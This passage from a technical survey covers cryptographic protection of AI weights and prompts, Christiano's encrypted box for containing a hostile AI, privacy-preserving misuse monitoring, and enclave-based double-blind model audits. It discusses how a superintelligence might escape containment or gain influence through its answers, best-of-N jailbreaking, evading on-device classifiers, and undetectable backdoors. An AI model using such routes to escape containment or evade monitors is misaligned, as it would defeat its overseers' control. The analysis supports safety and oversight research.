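The 2020 construction was a theoretical result. Schneier welcomed it in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) but expected even simple calculations to take days. Buterin estimates in *Obfuscation* (2026) that the running time of the most rigorous schemes is somewhere above λ¹⁰, where λ is the security level in bits, typically 100 or 120. For λ = 100, λ¹⁰ is 10²⁰. Buterin writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, published a month later, that running one of these schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

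These schemes spend much of their time converting functional encryption into obfuscation. In functional encryption, a special key reveals the result of one particular function on encrypted data and nothing else about the data. The conversion normally requires running the encryption procedure inside itself, once for every bit of the input.

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, replace these nested encryptions with matrix multiplications. They estimate that this makes the conversion at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, so it takes a negligible share of the total running time. The functional encryption is still slow, and they describe iO as "far from practical". Buterin calls Diamond iO's running time "planetary" instead of "galactic", and thinks a few more optimisations might make it usable for some purposes.

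Diamond iO's speed comes with less certain security, because it relies on two assumptions besides ordinary LWE. One of them, all-product LWE, is new, and Buterin describes such assumptions as "braver" and less tested.

Diamond iO's structure would suit an AI model well. It computes a public function f(x, z) on an input x and a hidden value z, so x could be the prompt and z the weights. The person running the program computes f under FHE, with z encrypted. A second layer of cryptography then decrypts the result, but only if it comes from that exact computation. Because this layer adds work on top of FHE, an obfuscated model would be even slower than an FHE model.

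Existing implementations are nowhere near that size. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a summary of an interview with the Machina iO team that Suegami leads, obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. That input has only 16 possible values. By comparison, a 128-token prompt with a vocabulary of 128,000 takes up 2,176 bits.

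The team hopes to avoid obfuscating whole applications. Its project proposal, *MachinaIO*, describes a small obfuscated program containing an FHE secret key. Ordinary FHE would do the main computation, and the program would decrypt the result only if given a valid proof that the computation was correct. But the program has to accept the proof as input, and suitable proofs are larger than 10 kilobytes, or about 80,000 bits. The roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO* set a 2026 goal for input size of 64 bits or more.

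The security proof also requires some parameters to grow in proportion to 2ᴸ for an input of L bits. The team plans to ignore this until it builds a production system, because smaller parameters don't necessarily allow a practical attack. So even a fast version might lack the protection the proof describes.

### Giving away the program

Even if obfuscation became practical, a developer who gave the hospital an obfuscated model would still lose a lot of control over it. Buterin points out that an obfuscated program can't prevent anyone from copying it. A user can therefore get around any limit on the number of questions by going back to a fresh copy.

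The hospital could therefore query the model as often as its hardware allowed, without paying or being monitored. These conditions are ideal for model extraction and distillation, which require only the model's answers. The developer also couldn't withdraw the model after discovering a problem with it.

### Encrypting the weights under FHE

FHE can hide weights today, at least for small models. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the operator the ciphertexts and evaluation keys. The operator runs the model, bootstrapping as needed to reduce noise, and learns nothing about the weights from the ciphertexts.

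Encrypting the weights takes more computation than encrypting only the prompt. From the second layer onwards, both the weights and the activations are encrypted, so every product of the two needs a key switch. Eight billion weights would also grow from 16 gigabytes to about 8 terabytes, at about one kilobyte per encrypted number, as in the parameter set described earlier. Cerium's compression wouldn't help, because it depends on repeated values and a ciphertext looks random.

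The answer comes out encrypted under the developer's key. This works for a developer who rents machines from a cloud company and wants to protect the weights from it, since the developer can decrypt each answer and pass it on. It works less well for the hospital, which would have to send every encrypted answer to the developer, who could then read it.

The hospital could mask its answers with random numbers before the developer decrypts them, as the server does in Gazelle. But then the developer can't tell what it is decrypting, so a dishonest hospital could get it to decrypt masked weights instead of a masked answer. To prevent this, the developer would need a proof that each ciphertext is an answer, and such proofs are very slow for encrypted models. With CKKS, the developer would also have to add noise to each result to protect the secret key.

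### Christiano's encrypted box

Some writers on AI risk have proposed using the same technique to contain a dangerous AI. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano imagines a program that can improve itself and might be extremely dangerous to run. He assumes that researchers have an automatic test for whether an AI is "friendly", meaning safe for humanity, but don't yet know how to build an AI that passes it.

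The proposal works like this:

1. The researchers encrypt the AI's code, along with any information it needs, and keep the secret key well away from the computer.
2. The computer runs the code under FHE for a limited time. All output stays encrypted.
3. The researchers delete the AI and run the friendliness test on its output, also under encryption. They decrypt only the result of the test, which is one bit.
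4. If the output fails, they do nothing more. If it is the code of an AI that passes, they run that AI under encryption and decrypt only what it produces.

Christiano argues that the encrypted AI cannot detectably affect the world through its computation. If it could, an observer could use the effect to tell its ciphertext from that of a harmless program, which would break the encryption.

The researchers could also use the method for problems other than building a friendly AI. They could ask for the solution to a problem that has one correct answer, and decrypt the AI's answer only if an automatic check confirms it. Christiano acknowledges that if several answers would pass, the AI's choice among them gives it some influence over people.

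### Why Barak's theorem doesn't rule it out

An early reader objected that Barak and colleagues had proved that nobody can run an encrypted program without decrypting it. On this view, FHE can encrypt a program's data but not the program.

Christiano replied that the distinction between programs and data doesn't matter here. A program can be the input to an interpreter, another program that reads and runs code. The interpreter can be public while the code it reads is encrypted. The difference between FHE and obfuscation is that FHE keeps the output encrypted, while obfuscation leaves it readable.

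The attack in the 2001 counterexample works only if the attacker can read the answer. An operator with encrypted versions of C and D can still run D on C, but the result is an encrypted 1 or 0, and the operator can't tell which without the key.

Obfuscation would become relevant if the researchers didn't want anyone to hold the key. Christiano also considered destroying the key and leaving behind a mechanism that could decrypt only the output of an approved AI. He thought this was probably impossible on ordinary computers. The small obfuscated program in the Machina iO proposal would be such a mechanism.

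### The test is the weak point

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thought the situation Christiano described was very unlikely to arise. People would have to be able to build a hostile superintelligence and to prove an AI friendly even if a hostile one had designed it, yet be unable to build a friendly AI themselves. The proofs he had in mind were meant to preserve the programmers' good intentions as an AI changed itself, and would not be strong enough to check a finished AI from a hostile source.

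Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so it could make sense to let the AI look for the proof. But he agreed that even defining friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem. In the same discussion, he said the scheme's weak point was the friendliness test, not the quarantine.

### Trask's encrypted network and Terrisse's plan

In 2017, Andrew Trask showed how to train a small neural network on unencrypted data while keeping its weights encrypted. Trask said this would let developers train valuable models on insecure computers without risking theft. Because the network's predictions would also be encrypted, a human with the secret key could choose to unlock either the whole network or just individual predictions, which seemed safer to Trask.

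Trask also suggested that, from the AI's perspective, the outside world would be encrypted too. This is misleading, because encryption doesn't change what a program computes. An encrypted network trained on readable text learns the same things about the world as an unencrypted one, but nobody can read the result without the key.

Lysandre Terrisse, who began a similar project in 2023, worried that a superintelligence might break any encryption that depends on a hard mathematical problem. Terrisse planned to use a quantum scheme by Min Liang, which is meant to be secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and to have a computer check the proof. According to Terrisse, programs would run at most three times slower, but only on a quantum computer.

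Even if the box were built and thousands of cryptographers approved it, Terrisse put the chance that a superintelligence could find a flaw at around 95%. When a reader asked why anyone would run an AI whose output they couldn't see, Terrisse replied that the aim was to make it less disastrous if somebody ran a superintelligence anyway, not to get useful work from one. Terrisse also warned that a box could give people false confidence, and that someone could use one to harm an AI if it were conscious.

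### The case against on cost and usefulness

A later post on LessWrong, the forum where Christiano's proposal appeared, accepts that encrypted containment could work in principle but argues that it will cost too much. It estimates that encrypting an AI's whole development, including training and safety tests, would slow it by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Even if hardware breakthroughs cut this to a factor of ten, it argues, no company under competitive pressure would multiply its training budget by ten. Developers also make money by deploying AI, so the companies most able to build such a box have the least reason to build it.

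The post's calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that the computation required doubles with each additional step in a sequence of operations, which would make any deep model impossible to run. With bootstrapping, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and several groups have run all 32 layers of a Llama model under encryption. But the overhead of encrypted inference is still within the post's range, and training a leading model takes far more computation than answering a prompt. So the economic argument still holds for the most capable models, which are the ones a box would be for.

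The post's last objection is that success would also be dangerous, because whoever had the keys and ran the safety tests would decide whether the world got access to a superintelligence. It suggests dividing the keys and the computation among several countries or institutions, but estimates that doing this with MPC would make the system another hundred times slower. A reader proposed replacing FHE with MPC altogether, which would be faster and wouldn't need unproven mathematical assumptions. The box would then stay secure only as long as the parties didn't pool their shares.

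### Splitting the key

A group can split a key among, for example, three people so that any two can decrypt together but none can alone. Adi Shamir's 1979 method does this with a straight line whose height at 0 is the key. For the toy scheme's secret key, 13, and a random slope of 4, the three people receive the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 21 and 25. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key. One point alone fits every possible key, because the slope could be anything. Groups that want to require three or more people to decrypt use a curve instead of a line.

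They can decrypt without putting the key together. To decrypt the ciphertext (57, 931), they need 57 × 13. The first person computes 57 × 17 = 969 and the second computes 57 × 21 = 1,197. Following the line back to 0 gives 2 × 969 − 1,197 = 741, which is 57 × 13. Then 931 − 741 = 190, which decodes to 3 as before. In a real system, each person adds noise to their contribution so that it doesn't reveal their share.

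The threshold is a compromise between the risk of collusion and the risk of losing the data. If any three of five people can decrypt, three who conspire can secretly open whatever they like, but if all five must take part, one lost share makes the data permanently unreadable. The Machina iO proposal gives the need for a committee to stay honest and online as a main reason for developing obfuscation.

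### What the key controls

Whoever controls the key to an encrypted model can refuse to decrypt an answer, and can make every encrypted copy of the model useless by destroying the key. The owner of an obfuscated program can't do either. Splitting the key prevents any one person from making these decisions alone.

But the key-holders have to decide whether to open an answer before they can read it. They can rely on a test that runs under encryption, as in Christiano's proposal, but the test makes the same mistakes as it would on readable text. Five people who approve the release know no more about the answer than one person would. Encryption does ensure that nobody sees the answers that fail the test.

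The key also controls only the encrypted copies. Unless the developer trained the model under encryption from the start, as Trask did on a very small scale, the weights existed in plaintext at some point. A plaintext backup or stolen copy runs without the key. Encrypting another copy of a model such as Llama 3.1 8B wouldn't restrict anyone, because Meta has published its weights.

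## Inspecting and overseeing models that run in secret, from 2020

Splitting a key determines who can decrypt an answer, but overseeing AI usually involves reading much more than single answers. Providers search prompts for signs of misuse, and outside inspectors want to examine the models themselves. Both tasks are harder when the prompts or weights are secret. Since about 2020, researchers and companies have tried to build systems that allow specific checks without revealing all the prompts or weights.

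### Why providers want to read prompts

Chatbot providers typically use automated classifiers to look for misuse, pass suspicious conversations to human reviewers and report the most serious cases to the police. Christakis and Swire (2026) point out in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that these steps all depend on the provider being able to read the conversations.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts to its most capable models for 30 days because some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. A classifier can also detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. An OpenAI executive gave a similar example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention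 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some business customers have also been victims of misuse, carried out with their stolen credentials. These cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

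Anthropic expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", according to a risk report that Axios quotes. That suggests the company believes its argument, though it doesn't show how many attacks the stored prompts have helped catch. LawAI, which studies law and AI, thinks even government-mandated monitoring may be justified if it focuses on the most serious threats.

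### Why users want them not to

In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green warns that AI systems will turn people's private data into compact summaries of their lives. These systems may eventually hold complete information about their users, and Green doubts they will always work in the users' interest.

Christakis had earlier studied five leading chatbots, whose users discuss their health, money and legal problems. He concluded that terms of service that reserve broad rights for the provider are a poor basis for trust. Monitoring also affects every user, though the police are interested in very few of them. Christakis and Swire add that investigators already have location records, device metadata and cloud backups, so they would still have other evidence if they lost access to some chatbot conversations.

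Businesses also have legal reasons to limit who sees their data. Banks and drug companies told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so any human reviewer has to be one of their own staff.

There is some room for compromise between privacy and safety, because the argument for privacy is strongest against human readers and lasting records, and safety oversight mostly requires software that can compare requests over time.

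### Moderation inside an enclave

In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode of its WhatsApp chatbot that runs in enclaves. It extends Private Processing, a system in which the user's device encrypts each request with a temporary key. According to Meta (2025), neither Meta nor WhatsApp can access this key. A relay run by Fastly hides the user's identity from Meta.

Moderation continues inside the enclave. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers can also trigger a refusal. The user sees the refusal, but Meta, which sets the rules, sees neither the prompt nor the classifier's result, so it can't observe how the rules work in practice.

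The classifiers miss the same things inside the enclave as they would elsewhere, such as new jailbreaks and harmful requests disguised as fiction. The enclave also deletes its data after each request, so it can't compare requests from different accounts, a kind of detection Anthropic considers essential.

Providers gain a legal advantage from not knowing what users say. Recent lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew or should have known, and careful monitoring produces evidence that plaintiffs can use. Christakis and Swire therefore think accountability must move to the design stage, when the company decides what its classifiers should block.

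The privacy of Incognito Chat depends on the hardware. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, and Meta fixed the eight serious ones before using it. But the system runs on AMD's SEV-SNP, the type of enclave that Mior and Skyfall broke into later that year.

### Logs that the customer keeps

OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced another compromise for business customers in 2026, in which the provider's software does the monitoring but the customer can keep the records.

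OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, describes how it works. When a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and keeps them in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against an account.

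Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers store the logs under their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. This should work well if a thief is using a customer's password, but less well if the customer is the attacker, since the attacker would then receive the flags. OpenAI's design handles that case better because OpenAI also gets a signal.

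In both systems, software still processes readable prompts on ordinary servers, so the promise mainly concerns what employees can see. Sai Deep Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues more generally that such technology can improve both safety and privacy. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems.

### Checks on the user's device

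A provider that receives only encrypted prompts could put a classifier on the user's phone or computer to check each prompt before it is encrypted. The user would still keep the decryption key. The software could show the classifier's result only to the user, as a warning, or also send it to the provider.

The main weakness is that the user controls the device. An attacker could remove the classifier, and the server would receive the same kind of ciphertext either way. The attacker could also privately test different wordings against the classifier until one passed. The device could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the check had run, but this would require extra computation on the device. For honest users, the worry is that a later update could change what the classifier detects.

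### Classifiers under encryption

With FHE, the operator could run the classifier on the encrypted prompt to get an encrypted flag f, close to 1 for a harmful request and close to 0 otherwise. The operator would then multiply the encrypted list that selects each token by 1 − f, which leaves the list almost unchanged for a harmless request and reduces its entries to nearly zero for a harmful one. The operator would thus block the harmful answer without knowing it had done so.

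The flag, f, has to be very close to 0 or 1. If f were 0.9, the list would shrink to a tenth of its size, and the user could multiply it by ten to recover it. The operator can sharpen the flag by replacing f with 3f² − 2f³, which turns 0.9 into 0.972 and 0.1 into 0.028. Applying this formula four times in total brings 0.9 within a billionth of 1 in exact arithmetic, so only errors from CKKS would be left.

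Running the classifier would add little computing time compared with generating an answer. If the classifier were as large as Bel-0's model and ran at the same speed, checking a 128-token prompt would take about five seconds on eight B200s.

Only the user holds the key, so only the user can see the verdict, which appears as an empty answer. A provider that wanted to count violations or close accounts would need someone to decrypt the flag. It could ask the user's software to do this, but a dishonest user would report 0. A committee holding shares of the key could decrypt flags reliably, but it could also decrypt prompts.

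Any design that gives the provider a classifier's verdict also reveals something about the prompt. A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. Users would therefore need a trustworthy outsider to approve what the classifier detects and how often it reports.

### Statistics without names

A provider might instead want to know only how common a kind of misuse is. Secret sharing can provide such totals. Suppose three users' devices have the flags 1, 0 and 1, and each splits its flag into two shares that add up to it modulo 100:

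| User | Flag | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second | 0 | 58 | 42 |
| Third | 1 | 90 | 11 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 2 | 85 | 17 |

The servers publish 85 and 17, which add up to 102 and wrap around to 2. Everyone can see that there were two violations, but neither server knows who committed them. The method uses no key, and the protection lasts as long as the servers don't pool their shares.

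Such totals could show that a new jailbreak was spreading, but they couldn't help stop a particular attacker. A dishonest device can also submit a false flag. If the servers publish one total that includes a certain user and another that doesn't, the difference reveals that user's flag, so the servers should add random noise to the totals.

The compromises differ in who can decrypt the prompt and who learns the verdict:

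| Method | Who can decrypt the prompt | Who sees the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier in an enclave | User's device and the enclave | User |
| OpenAI's customer-held logs | Customer and automated systems | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| Anthropic's customer-held logs | Customer and automated systems | Customer |
| Classifier on the device | User | User, and the provider if the software reports to it |
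| Classifier under FHE | User | User |
| Aggregate statistics | User | Everyone sees the total |

Only the customer-held logs are designed for comparing requests over time and then identifying an account. They also give the provider's systems the most access to readable text.

### Structured transparency

Outside inspection has a similar problem, with secrets on both sides. A developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and an evaluator doesn't want the developer to see the test questions, because they might end up in the training data. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, divide such problems into five parts. For a test with secret weights and secret questions, they look like this:

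| Part | What it requires in the test | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody reads the weights or questions while the computer uses them | FHE, MPC or an enclave |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the result to the weights or questions | Publishing only a total score, perhaps with noise |
| Input verification | The weights and questions are the genuine ones | Signatures and published fingerprints |
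| Output verification | The result comes from the agreed computation | Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof |
| Flow governance | The agreed parties decide what runs and who gets the result | Joint approval or split keys |

FHE by itself provides only input privacy, so the framework is useful mainly because it shows which other tools a test needs.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

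OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the privacy software PySyft, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Neither side risked a real secret, because the pilot used the small public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

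Each side first published a mock version of its asset, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real assets. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code, and an enclave with an H100 ran it. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. The transfer and computation took 71 seconds of that, and the human steps took most of the rest.

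*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) added a way to check that the model a provider serves is the one that was audited. An enclave tests the model and publishes a signed record that ties the score to fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the test code. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, the hardware confirms that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the record.

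They tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave used only four processor cores and no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, about the same as Bel-0 under FHE on eight B200s, while an ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens a second.

Processing 100,000 tokens costs $5.80 on an ordinary processor with the enclave, 48 times the $0.12 it costs on a GPU. The paper's lower figure of 21.7 times compares a GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with a GPU enclave.

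Compression made the audit less informative because the protocol lets a provider serve the full-precision model based on an audit of the compressed one. The compressed model got 51.4% of general-knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on the GPU, so an inspector should treat the audit score as an approximation.

### The first trial with real secrets

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on unpublished questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to keeping a student from seeing an exam in advance. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

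The research institute AVERI tested the model with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. No model had processed these questions before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test about harmful content in a local context. PySyft coordinated the tests in an enclave on Google's cloud, with an Intel TDX processor and one H100 GPU. The model's size isn't public, but its uncompressed weights fit in the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory.

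Each side's code may also contain secrets, so neither can publish it for review. The design lets a party hide parts of its code if software can confirm that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the questions or the model's responses.

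The evaluators had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Some of Gemini's code relied on Google's own functions, which the team could neither inspect fully nor add to the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation.

An enclave is supposed to protect data unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. In this test, the cloud provider was Google, the company AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. Google physically controls the machines, and TEE.fail and DDRop have shown that someone with such control can compromise a TDX enclave. Nothing suggests that Google did this, but running the test on another company's cloud would have given stronger evidence.

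| Trial | Model | Secrets at stake | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2 | None; both assets were stand-ins | Under 5% (Nvidia's figure) |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | None; public model and benchmarks | 48 times the cost of a GPU |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Commercial weights and unpublished questions | Under 5% (Nvidia's figure) |

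The 2026 report is evidence that such a test can run, but it gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether the model is safe. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review. Larger models will also need many connected enclaves, which the team has not yet tried.

### Is asking questions enough?

All these trials tested a model only by asking it questions and examining its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. Someone who can only ask questions may never find a rare prompt that triggers a failure. An auditor with the weights can also look for representations of particular concepts in the activations, use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, or fine-tune it to see whether dangerous abilities return.

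*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more modestly that questioning a model is the minimum for an informative audit, and leaves open when auditors need deeper access. Questioning tests the system as users will encounter it, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

Developers have serious reasons to withhold weights, which take a huge investment to produce and may have dangerous uses. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had received a leading model's weights just so the evaluator could keep a benchmark secret, although some evaluators with close ties to a developer get direct access for high-stakes tests.

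Another solution is to bring the auditor to the weights. In November 2026, OpenAI began hosting assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. On-site work allows more open-ended research than a fixed program in an enclave, but the developer controls the building and could presumably learn more about the auditors' methods.

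### Which deeper checks could run under FHE?

An evaluator could encrypt the test questions and keep the key, while the developer kept the weights. At Bel-0's speed, 500 multiple-choice questions of up to 128 tokens would take about 40 minutes, because each needs only one output token. Five hundred answers of 300 tokens would take about 25 hours. A model with a trillion weights would need about four months on one machine to produce those 500 answers, at the six hours per answer estimated earlier.

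Some deeper checks would add little computation. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations that indicates whether a concept is present. It takes one multiplication and 12 rotations for a hidden state with 4,096 numbers. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes, takes one addition at each place where the evaluator applies it.

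But the developer would have to return only the probe's final score and limit the number of probes. The evaluator has the key, so if it received the activations, it could decrypt them and use them to solve for the weights, much as the dishonest client did in the attack on Gazelle and Delphi.

Searching automatically for inputs that make a model fail is much slower. Each step normally requires a backward pass, which computes how the output depends on every part of the input and takes about twice as much computation as running the model. If that ratio also held under encryption, a 500-step search would take about two hours for a single prompt on Bel-0's hardware.

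Fine-tuning on encrypted data would turn the weights into ciphertexts too, which requires extra storage and computation. Training a small encrypted add-on instead would avoid much of that overhead. For a leading model, checks that involve fine-tuning are practical today only in an enclave or on the developer's premises.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection would find, even with full access to the weights and training data. Publishing or sharing weights therefore can't guarantee that an inspector will know everything a model might do. However, the full-access result covers only specific training methods, so it doesn't show that inspecting a language model is useless.

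### Verification between rivals

Competing companies or states might agree on limits, for example on how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Each would want proof that the others were complying, but would also want to keep its own models secret.

Trask and colleagues cite Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* as a seminal work on this problem. In it, AI chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run produced them. They would check the records by repeating short stretches of training on hardware that both sides trust, so the weights would never have to leave that hardware.

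Inspectors can detect a forbidden run by checking a modest sample of a developer's chips. If the run used 1% of the chips, the chance that a random sample of 300 would include none of those used is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But this works only if the inspectors know about all the chips, so the proposal also requires tracking chips from the factory onwards.

Claims about a model in use are easier to verify. A company could use the signed records of Schnabl and colleagues to show a rival that its public service runs weights that passed an agreed test. In their example, a self-driving car's operator proves in court that the model in control during an accident was the audited one.

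However, rival states may not trust the same hardware. The enclaves in these trials depend on American companies, which another government might suspect of helping the US government. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several kinds of enclave, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result more credible but puts the weights and the questions at greater risk, because breaking any one enclave would expose them.

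Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on a manufacturer, but they are far too slow to verify a large training run. Proving a single pass through a language model can take minutes, and such a run needs many millions of passes. Even a perfect proof would cover only the computation that a state had declared. Its rivals would still need inspectors, chip sales records or intelligence to find out whether it was training another model in an undeclared data centre.
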